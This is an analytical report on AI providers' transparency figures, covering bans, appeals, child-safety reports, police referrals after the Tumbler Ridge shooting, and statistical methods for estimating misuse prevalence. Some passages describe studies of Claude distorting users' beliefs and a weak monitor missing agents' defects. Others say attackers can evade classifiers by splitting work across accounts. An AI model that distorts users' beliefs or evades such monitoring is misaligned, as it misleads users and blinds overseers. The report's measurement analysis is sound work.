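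According to the letter, Anthropic's staff had reviewed the signals and confirmed the automated system's findings. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. Spending five minutes reviewing each ban would take more than 650 people working eight hours every day. It seems more likely that reviewers approve many bans in batches or spend seconds on most of them. Batch review may be reasonable for 1,000 identical spam accounts, but it would be less reassuring for someone who has just submitted a passport to verify their identity.

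The complaints can't show how common wrongful bans are. Most are unverified, they come from people who chose to post, and users have little reason to publish evidence that would justify their own bans. They also concern events after June 2026, so they don't help explain the 10.6% overturn rate.

### When outsiders review the decision

EU law allows users to take some disputes with online platforms to an independent body, whose decisions aren't binding. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 74% of the disputes where it could review the content.

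That is seven times Anthropic's overturn rate, and it's tempting to conclude that companies overlook most of their mistakes when they review themselves. But the two rates cover very different cases. Anthropic's appeals all come from people who lost their accounts, while many of the Appeals Centre's disputes come from people who wanted a platform to remove somebody else's post. The more detailed Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, separates them:

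| Dispute | Cases with content reviewed | Platform overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform left reported content online | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed the user's content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended the user's account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Of the three, account suspensions are the most comparable to Claude bans and have the lowest overturn rate. The overall rate rose from 59% in that report to 74% in the November one, probably partly because of scams that platforms had left online. The Centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 such cases, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). A rate that combines these cases with suspensions can rise simply because more people report scams.

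Platforms also affect the result by withholding evidence. By March 2026, the Centre had received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, and more than 5,000 of them fell within its scope. It asked the platforms for the last post that had supposedly broken the rules, but in the vast majority of cases they did not supply it. The Centre then decides in the user's favour by default, without judging whether the suspension was correct.

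Default decisions made up 72% of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions in the year to March. The Centre sensibly leaves them out of its 59% overturn rate, since including them would have raised it to 88%. The remaining cases may still be unrepresentative. If platforms tend to supply content when they are confident about a decision, the 35% rate for suspensions underestimates the rate for all disputed suspensions. If they mostly supply whatever is easy to find, the estimate could be too high or too low. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two.

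The same problem affects User Rights, a similar body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work at User Rights, reports that the body found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. Where User Rights carried out a substantive legal review, the figure was 72.1%. In disputes over restricted content where it needed the platform to supply the material, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, almost always in the user's favor.

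A decision in the user's favour may also have no effect. Eder and colleagues report that the outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in close to 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. By contrast, Anthropic overturns bans itself, so each overturned ban should mean that a user got an account back.

These disputes are also a tiny, self-selected group. MyJoyOnline, a news site, points out that platforms in Europe take down hundreds of millions of pieces of content a year, so the Centre hears about fewer than one in several thousand. Its results are good evidence that an outside reviewer will find mistakes that a platform's own process missed, but weak evidence of how often platforms make mistakes. The evidence is weaker still for AI companies, because the Centre's report on the year to March 2026 listed six social media services that it covered and no chatbots.

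Chatbot bans would probably also be harder to review. A social media post is usually short and often public, whereas an AI provider may ban someone over a pattern across months of private conversations, or over signs that several accounts belong to the same person. If platforms struggle to supply one post, an outside body would need much more cooperation to judge such a ban.

### Other providers

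OpenAI's totals can't be compared with Anthropic's, because OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, has no company-wide total for bans, appeals or overturns. For January to June 2026, it lists 620 government requests for non-content user data, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests, along with child-safety reports and links to OpenAI's EU reports. Anthropic's main transparency page lists 11.4 million bans. The lack of an OpenAI figure doesn't mean that OpenAI bans fewer people, and Anthropic has exposed itself to more criticism by publishing more.

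OpenAI's omission doesn't show what Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI or the Chinese providers disclose about their own AI services, and totals from some of them would need careful interpretation. A person can use Google's Gemini with the same account as their email, and xAI's Grok with their account on the social network X. Google could cut off someone's access to Gemini but leave their email account open. Anthropic would probably count that as a ban, but Google might not. A company-wide total for Google or X would also include people banned for spam or harassment unrelated to AI.

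## What do reports to child-protection bodies and police show?

A report to an outside authority can lead to an arrest or the rescue of a child, while a ban affects only a user's access to the service. US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, but providers mostly decide when to contact the police about threats of violence. The child-safety figures should therefore be easier to compare between companies than the figures on police reports, but they can still be very misleading.

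### What counts as one report

US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking once they become aware of it, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Checking uploads against NCMEC's list of hashes is voluntary. The number of reports therefore rises with how hard a company searches, and a company that barely looks may report almost nothing without breaking the reporting rule.

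Changes in the law also affect the totals. The REPORT Act of 2024 required providers to report enticement and trafficking as well, and raised the maximum fines for knowingly failing to report. Reports of child sex trafficking rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025. NCMEC attributes the jump to the act, and trafficking itself is very unlikely to have grown tenfold in a year.

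Reports also don't correspond one-to-one with offenders, children or images. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user, or about the same image found in different places. Its count includes follow-up reports that add information about the worst cases. One report can contain many files, and OpenAI counts a file again when it finds it in another account.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

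OpenAI's first-half figures for three years show how much this matters. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, an extract from a WIRED story, provides the 2024 figures. The last column is calculated.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
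| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports rose 79-fold, but the number of pieces of content rose only 23-fold. At the earlier rate of 3.4 pieces per report, OpenAI would have filed about 22,000 reports in the first half of 2025. The totals don't show whether OpenAI changed how it groups files or the cases themselves changed.

In the WIRED story, OpenAI said the increase came from expanding its capacity to review reports in late 2024, from more of its products accepting image uploads, and from more people using them. User growth can't explain the whole increase, because ChatGPT's weekly users rose only about eightfold over a longer period, from about 100 million in November 2023 to roughly 800 million two years later. The other two reasons are plausible, and none of the three implies that the average user became more likely to seek abuse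 material. OpenAI's transparency page doesn't explain the further 69% rise in 2026.

Anthropic's total for the first half of 2026 is much smaller, at 15,079. It includes the 12,614 hash matches, the classifier's 2,018 finds, and 193 reports of grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254 reports. Some could be follow-up reports, but that is a guess.

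The breakdown is more useful than the total, because hash matches flag copies of known files, which can circulate for years. NCMEC has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over two decades. It may class a report of an image this widespread as "informational", a category it also uses for reports with too little detail for the police to act on. The 193 reports in Anthropic's smallest category could easily include more children in immediate danger than the 12,614 hash matches.

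OpenAI filed more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the same six months. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT has a worse problem, because ChatGPT probably has far more users, it can generate images, and OpenAI reports requests for abuse material as well as uploads. Anthropic says its detection covers material that users upload to its first-party services.

OpenAI's next totals will be even harder to interpret because of a new image classifier it announced in November 2026. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That would roughly double the share of flagged images that are abusive. The number of reports could then fall a lot without any change in abuse, unless reviewers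 already removed most false flags before OpenAI filed its reports, in which case the number should hardly change.

At the same time, OpenAI is introducing warnings for users who seek abuse material in ChatGPT. It will delete the flagged conversation and pause the account for 24 hours, and repeated violations may lead to a ban or a report to the authorities. The legal duty to report actual abuse material still applies. But some people may stop after a warning, and others may move to another service, so a fall in reports would be hard to attribute to either the warnings or the classifier.

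### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC's count of reports connected with generative AI is the most misleading total in this area, because it seems to show a steep rise in people using AI to make abuse material. *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 such reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025.

However, Amazon AI Services filed more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data for training its models. These reports concerned files that Amazon had collected, often from the public web, and had nothing to do with what users asked a model to do. Without them, the rise from 2024 to 2025 is about sixfold instead of 22-fold. NCMEC's breakdown for 2025 is as follows:

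| What the report concerned | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon's training data | more than 1.1 million |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, with no text prompt included | more than 145,000 |
| A connection with AI, but too little information to know what it was | more than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate material by uploading a file and using text prompts | more than 30,000 |
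| Other companies' training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | more than 3,000 |

In its annual report, NCMEC says more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made material. That figure appears to be the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 in the table. If so, about four-fifths of those reports included no text prompt. Some of the people in these cases surely wanted the model to alter the image, but it's hard to be confident from a file alone about what each of them was attempting.

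NCMEC's figure of 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025 was misunderstood for months. The New York Times first presented them as reports of AI-generated material, then issued a correction saying that the number also included attempts to create such material. The correction was still wrong, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, because nearly 80% of the reports involved no AI-generated abuse material. Those reports were overwhelmingly of known images found in training data.

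Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, blames the reporting form as well as Amazon. Companies tick the same "Generative AI" box whether they have found an old image in training data, a newly generated image or a text prompt asking for one. NCMEC can't tell these apart unless the company adds details.

Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said that Amazon provided almost no information about where the material came from or whether it was still online, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon replied that it is deliberately cautious when scanning training data, that these scans can't provide the detail that consumer products can, and that it knew of no case of its models generating such material. Amazon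 was right to remove the images from its training data. But although it made by far the most AI-related reports, there may have been very little misuse of this kind by its users.

Other AI companies also sent reports that the police could do little with. NCMEC named 12 companies for which more than half of the reports in 2025 lacked enough information to locate the offence. They included Amazon AI Services, Elon Musk's X.AI, the chatbot company Character Technologies and the image-generation company Invoke AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. NCMEC says that Amazon AI Services and X.AI improved significantly in early 2026.

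The Washington Times (2026) points out that false positives can overwhelm investigators, who then waste time on bogus leads. The law punishes companies for knowingly failing to report, so a cautious company has a reason to send doubtful cases and let NCMEC sort them out.

Companies also miss AI-generated material. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff categorised more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated, while the companies had labelled only about 11,000 that way. Although companies fail to recognise most AI-generated images, the number of reports with the AI box ticked can still be far too high as a measure of such images. Google publishes its total number of reports to NCMEC but, at least as of late 2025, not the share related to AI.

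### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and injured about 25 before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. Human reviewers then examined the account. CP24 (2026), a Canadian news channel, reported that OpenAI had confirmed that staff considered a referral and decided against it. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police.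 Edelson has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral source for how the company reached the decision.

The classifier flagged the account, a person reviewed it and OpenAI banned it, so the case would count as a success in a table of enforcement actions. But the user got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. OpenAI discovered that account after the police released her name.

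O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. In June 2025 the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. It had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

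According to the letter, OpenAI started refining the referral criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that the shooting did not cause the rule change. After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI made new commitments to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, better detect banned users who return, and periodically check the thresholds in its automated systems. It also promised to keep strengthening the referral criteria with Canadian experts.

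OpenAI published its referral criteria on April 28, 2026. The test is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and the user need not have stated a target, means or timing. Staff assess the most serious cases with structured criteria and can consult mental-health and behavioural experts. The main test is almost the same as the one OpenAI says it used in 2025, and the change is mostly in how much evidence it requires. That change might greatly increase the number of referrals, but a reader who compared only the short versions of the two rules could miss it.

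British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without the chat history, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's decision in June 2025 was reasonable on the evidence it had, or whether the old criteria were too strict.

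### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the company left out:

- the countries and agencies that received the referrals
- how many concerned a threat to a specific person
- how many led to an arrest or charge
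- the totals for earlier quarters
- the number of users or conversations

OpenAI could fill some of these gaps more easily than others. It must know how many referrals it made in the second quarter, and publishing that number alone would show whether referrals are rising. Police forces may never tell OpenAI what happened to a case, so its data on outcomes will probably be incomplete.

Two hundred referrals among 800 million weekly users would be roughly one for every four million. The user figure is from late 2025, so the true rate was probably lower if ChatGPT kept growing. The referral rate also depends on detection, as the ban rate does, so it does not measure how many users are dangerous.

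OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

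Those dates put the start of the man's detention around June 20, so the referral behind it would have been made in the second quarter at the latest and would not be one of the 200 that OpenAI was describing. It's also too early to call the case a success, because OpenAI may have saved a child's life, or a man may have spent nearly eight weeks in jail over things he never meant to do. The missing replies could matter because they might show whether the model treated the conversation as fiction or encouraged it.

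OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing any particular metric, including the number of referrals.

ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. These measures were due to start rolling out in November, partway through the period the first report will cover. If referrals fall in the fourth quarter, one possible reason is that ChatGPT ended some conversations before they became alarming enough to refer.

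### Missed threats and wrongful referrals

After Tumbler Ridge, the case for referring more people to the police is strong. CP24 quoted British Columbia's premier, David Eby, as saying that OpenAI's decision not to come forward had "resulted in the devastation" there. The police can also check things that OpenAI can't, such as whether someone owns a gun or has threatened people before. A referral lets them combine that information with the conversation, and if the person is innocent, the result is at best an awkward visit.

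But we know about the Tumbler Ridge case because of how it ended. Suppose OpenAI bans 5,000 accounts a year over violent conversations and one of these users later commits a mass shooting. Referring all 5,000 would give the police a chance to stop that person, but they would also have 4,999 other people to investigate. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of accounts it bans for violence, so the real share of banned users who go on to commit a mass shooting could be much higher or lower.

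The harm done by a wrongful referral also depends on where the person lives. A conversation with a local officer is a small harm to accept for preventing a murder, but an armed raid or two months in jail is a serious one, and some governments would readily treat political anger as a violent threat. The list of countries is therefore perhaps the most important information missing from OpenAI's figure.

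Surveillance has drawbacks even when it leads to no referral. To find the 200 cases, OpenAI has to scan private conversations and let its staff read some of them. People who know this may stop telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts, including people it might have calmed down or persuaded to seek help. People with serious plans could switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no provider would see the conversation.

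Both sides of the argument depend on missing numbers. OpenAI's looser criteria seem reasonable for cases that trained people have reviewed in depth, given how much harm one missed attack can do. But a count of referrals isn't enough to judge whether the company applies these criteria well, since a low count could mean that OpenAI misses many threats and a high one could mean that it reports many harmless people.

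Anthropic's transparency page gives no number for referrals to the police, so there is nothing to compare with OpenAI's 200.

### Government requests for user data

Providers contact the authorities to make referrals, but they also receive government requests for data about a user, often in an investigation that began without the provider's help. OpenAI says it discloses data in response to these requests only when it receives valid legal process, such as a subpoena or search warrant, or believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

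OpenAI divides the requests into three types. Non-content requests are for details such as a user's name, email address and payment information. Content requests are for the text or files that went into or came out of the model. Emergency requests concern a risk to someone's life or safety.

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
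| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total grew from 71 to 794 in a year and a half. User growth probably explains some of this, and police have also had time to learn that chat histories can be useful evidence. The increase doesn't show that ChatGPT users commit more crimes, since a warrant may concern a fraud or murder in which the model played no part.

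A request also doesn't always produce data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests, 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. It doesn't explain why it disclosed nothing for the other nine emergency requests. It may have judged that they didn't meet its standard, or found no matching account. One request can also cover several accounts, and the 146 successful non-content requests produced data on 307 accounts. For 2026, OpenAI's main transparency page gives only the number of requests, so it doesn't show how many users' data the company disclosed.

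Adding the number of referrals to the number of government requests would count some people twice. If OpenAI refers a user and the police return with a warrant for the full conversation, the same case appears in both figures.

Companies report US national security requests separately, because the government allows them to publish the figures only in broad ranges. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 such requests, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic publishes its national security figures once a year, after a one-year delay.

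## How can the frequency of harmful use be estimated?

Bans, police referrals and child-safety reports all count cases that a provider found, whereas a prevalence estimate also includes the cases it missed.

Enforcement figures don't measure how common harmful content is. When Meta first published figures for hate speech on Facebook, its own systems had found 23.6% of the hate speech it removed, and people had found the rest. By October 2021 the systems' share was above 97%, according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). That percentage covers only what Meta removed. If Meta removed 100 posts and overlooked another 1,000, its systems could still have found 97% of the removals. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares prevalence to an air-quality reading, which gives the concentration of a pollutant in the air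 people breathe. A count of bans measures only how often a provider took action.

Prevalence is harder to measure because the provider has to look for violations among conversations that nobody flagged, where false positives can easily outnumber real cases.

### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 are probably the best-known prevalence figures for a chatbot. They concern distress rather than misuse, since telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts doesn't break a rule. But a provider measuring misuse would face the same problems.

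| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

OpenAI published only the percentages. The other columns assume 800 million weekly users and 18 billion weekly messages, the totals behind Gizmodo's conversions. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The number of people with at least one of these signs could be from 1.2 million to almost 3 million.

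A weekly figure also isn't enough to work out how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, and 7.8% if different people did each week.

OpenAI defined the cases using detailed guides to the features of a sensitive conversation, which it calls taxonomies. The two percentages for suicide measure different things, because the user figure covers only "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. For psychosis and mania, the definitions appear to match, and the figures imply about three such messages per affected person per week. Because OpenAI rounded its percentages, the true average could be below two or as high as five, but even five messages provide little text for distinguishing a delusion from a joke or a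 piece of fiction.

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when rating the model's answers. OpenAI gives no agreement rate for deciding whether a user showed signs of psychosis, which the prevalence estimate depends on. A simple agreement rate wouldn't be very informative, because two clinicians reading random conversations would agree on more than 99% of them, since almost all are obviously unaffected. A more useful measure would be how often they agree about the conversations that at least one of them marked as showing signs of psychosis.

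OpenAI called its estimates an initial analysis, warned that they might "change materially", and explained that it had to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases. But it published no sample size, margin of error or classifier error rates, and it didn't say whether it had adjusted the percentages for false positives. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 0.07% is more likely to be too high or too low.

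OpenAI's May 2026 update included no new prevalence figures. It reported that, in difficult tests where the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the share of safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The company had also started keeping short notes on serious safety concerns from earlier conversations. If it uses these notes in a future prevalence estimate, the number of detected cases could rise even if users are no more distressed than before.

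In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenage users. They spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures are reassuring about heavy use, but they don't measure how often teenagers in crisis send alarming messages, which can happen within a minute of use.

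Journalists mostly converted the percentages into numbers of people. The headline of Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* goes further than the data, because the estimates don't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been ill without it, and some may have received good advice. A study at one large medical centre found that psychosis linked to chatbots was rare but real, and that 61% of the cases were in patients having their first episode (Dolan, 2026, *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*). Hospital cases are better evidence of harm than signs in a chat, but they leave out people who never sought treatment, so they can't be used to check the 0.07% estimate.

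### Drawing a sample

The simplest way to estimate prevalence is to have people read randomly chosen conversations. If they read 100,000 and find 150 violations, the estimate is 0.15%. The usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share found and n is the number of conversations. This gives 0.13% to 0.17%. The width depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the service, so a provider with a billion conversations doesn't need a larger sample than one with ten million. Halving the interval takes four times as many conversations.

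The sample has to include every kind of conversation. If a provider leaves out temporary chats for privacy reasons, and people prefer temporary chats for things they want to hide, the estimate will be too low however many conversations its staff read. A provider that wants to estimate the share of users who misuse its model has to sample users rather than conversations. Otherwise someone with 200 conversations a week is 200 times as likely to enter the sample as someone with one.

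In the example above, reviewers spent almost all their time on the 99,850 harmless conversations. A provider can reduce this waste by sampling more heavily where violations are likely and giving each of those cases less weight in the total. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) gives the example of a poll of 200 people about a policy that 9.5% of the population supports, including half of one small group. A simple random sample has a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. If the pollster interviews twice as many people from the small group but keeps the total at 200, the margin falls to 3.4 points.

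The image-sharing site Pinterest uses a similar method every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site's sampling favours posts that many people saw and that its safety models scored as risky. In three policy areas, the share of violations in these samples was 6 to 11 times that in samples weighted only by views. The risk score affects only a post's chance of selection, which the calculation corrects for, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise but not systematically too high or too low.

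### Correcting for classifier error

Reading 100,000 conversations would take thousands of hours, so providers have a strong incentive to let a language model do the labelling. Its mistakes then become part of the estimate. The share of conversations it flags is

flagged share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

The first term is the real violations it catches and the second is the harmless conversations it flags by mistake. Solving for prevalence gives

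prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

Suppose a classifier flags 0.20% of conversations and has a recall of 80%. The table shows how the result depends on specificity.

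| Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.250% |
| 99.95% | 0.188% |
| 99.9% | 0.125% |
| 99.85% | 0.063% |
| 99.8% | 0% |

Lowering the specificity from 99.9% to 99.85% halves the estimate. At 99.8%, false positives alone would account for every flag. Below that, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction, replaces negative results with zero.

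Few providers could estimate specificity this precisely from an ordinary test set. If the classifier flags one of 1,000 conversations that people have confirmed as harmless, its estimated specificity is 99.9%, but the 95% interval runs from about 99.4% to almost 100%, so the true prevalence could be anything from zero to 0.25%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. With 100,000 confirmed harmless conversations, the range for prevalence would shrink to roughly 0.10% to 0.15%. But a provider whose staff had labelled 100,000 random conversations wouldn't need the classifier, because the labels alone would give an equally precise estimate.

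It is much cheaper to estimate precision from a random sample of the flags, and the formula then becomes

prevalence = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

In the example, a specificity of 99.9% corresponds to a precision of 50%, and 99.85% corresponds to 25%. Reviewing 1,000 flags would easily distinguish the two. This solves most of the false-positive problem if reviewers can recognise real cases, but the provider still has to know the recall. If recall is 40% instead of 80%, the prevalence is twice as high.

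A low flag rate can be almost meaningless when recall is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a language model that checks the work of AI agents handling transactions, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the types of defect. If such a checker flagged one case in ten, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%, though the paper offers this range only as a rough illustration. In one part of the study the checker flagged nothing, and no formula can produce a useful estimate from zero flags. The correction for classifier error is also unstable when a classifier does little better than chance, because it divides by recall + specificity − 1, which is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

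Both error rates also have to be the same in live traffic as in the test. For example, if novelists start using a chatbot to write about murder, a classifier for violent threats will probably make more mistakes.

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for cases in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming that the government was plotting against them. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale. It rated 0.076% of conversations as severe, and about one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

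The sample is large enough to narrow the first figure to between about 0.072% and 0.080%, counting sampling error alone. But if the larger model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,500 as severe, more than half of the severe cases would be false. In the validation test, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but a conversation that people considered moderate could be rated severe and still meet that standard. The first model also removed more than a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the estimate too low.

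The study by Sharma and colleagues doesn't measure how often people misuse Claude, because they deliberately excluded users with malicious intent. Their figure is the share of conversations in which the model behaved badly, so it can't confirm OpenAI's similar-looking 0.07%, which is the share of users who seemed unwell.

### Violations that nobody detected

A provider can estimate a classifier's recall by reviewing random samples of conversations with low and high risk scores. Suppose a provider has 100 million conversations, of which 1 million have high scores. Reviewers read 50,000 from each group and find 1,000 violations among the high scores and five among the low scores. Scaling up gives 20,000 violations with high scores and 9,900 with low scores, so the classifier's recall is about 67%.

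A third of the total in this example comes from five conversations. With so few, the 95% interval for missed violations runs from about 3,200 to 23,000, and recall could be anywhere from 46% to 86%. This is still far better than no estimate, and the interval would be much narrower for common problems such as spam or sexual content.

The method doesn't work well for rare uses such as weapons development. If one conversation in 10 million involved a serious attempt to build a biological weapon, the same provider would have ten of them, and reviewers who read 100,000 random conversations would have a 99% chance of finding none. The provider could then say only, with 95% confidence, that there were fewer than about 3,000. Reviewers may also fail to recognise a case, because someone who hides their purpose can ask what look like ordinary chemistry questions. The reading would also compete with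 other urgent work. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that already can't keep up with the disturbing messages in ChatGPT.

Testers can instead plant violations and count how many the system catches. If it catches 60 of 100, its recall on those cases is 60%. The provider doesn't have to search for rare events, because the testers create them. People outside the company can also run these tests. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents' accounts and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. ChatGPT sent the parents no alerts.

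OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have ended by then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert. Only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations produced any, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters' reporting.

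If the testers are right about the linking times, the result is strong evidence that the alerts fail for some new accounts. It's weaker evidence about teenagers who have used ChatGPT for months, because a system that looks for patterns over time may work better for them. The test also can't show whether detection or notification failed, since OpenAI's classifiers may have flagged the messages without an alert reaching the parents.

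For weapons work, the main difficulty is writing realistic test cases. Testers can only plant the methods they think of, but a capable attacker would look for others, spread the work over several accounts, and change approach after each block. High recall therefore shows only that the system catches the planted cases. Low recall is more informative, because a classifier that misses simple attempts by testers will probably miss skilled ones by attackers.

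Another method estimates the total number of violations from the overlap between two independent detectors, as biologists estimate fish populations by catching, marking and recatching fish. Suppose a classifier finds 600 real violations, a separate team of investigators finds 400, and 240 appear on both lists. The classifier caught 240 of the investigators' 400, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all violations, there are about 600 ÷ 0.6 = 1,000 in total. The two lists together contain 760, so neither detector found the other 240 or so.

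The calculation assumes that a violation's chance of being on one list doesn't depend on whether it is on the other. In practice, the classifier and the investigators both find blatant requests more easily than careful ones. If there were another 1,000 violations that neither could detect, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 1,000. The method therefore tends to underestimate concealed misuse. With only a few known weapons cases, the lists might not overlap at all, and the formula would then divide by zero.

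None of these methods can give a credible rate for rare misuse by people who hide it well. A provider can put an upper limit on how often the kinds of misuse its reviewers would recognise occur, and it can show which planted attacks its systems catch. I would be suspicious of any provider that claimed to know more precisely how many of its users were working on weapons.

### What Meta and YouTube measure

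Social media companies have published prevalence figures for years. Meta and YouTube both estimate the share of all views that are of violating content. They count views because a post can do more harm when more people see it. Most chatbot conversations have only one reader, so an AI provider would have to count conversations or users instead. Ideally, it would also separate requests that the model refused from those it answered.

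| | Meta | YouTube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the company reports | A range for each policy area it measures | One overall rate |
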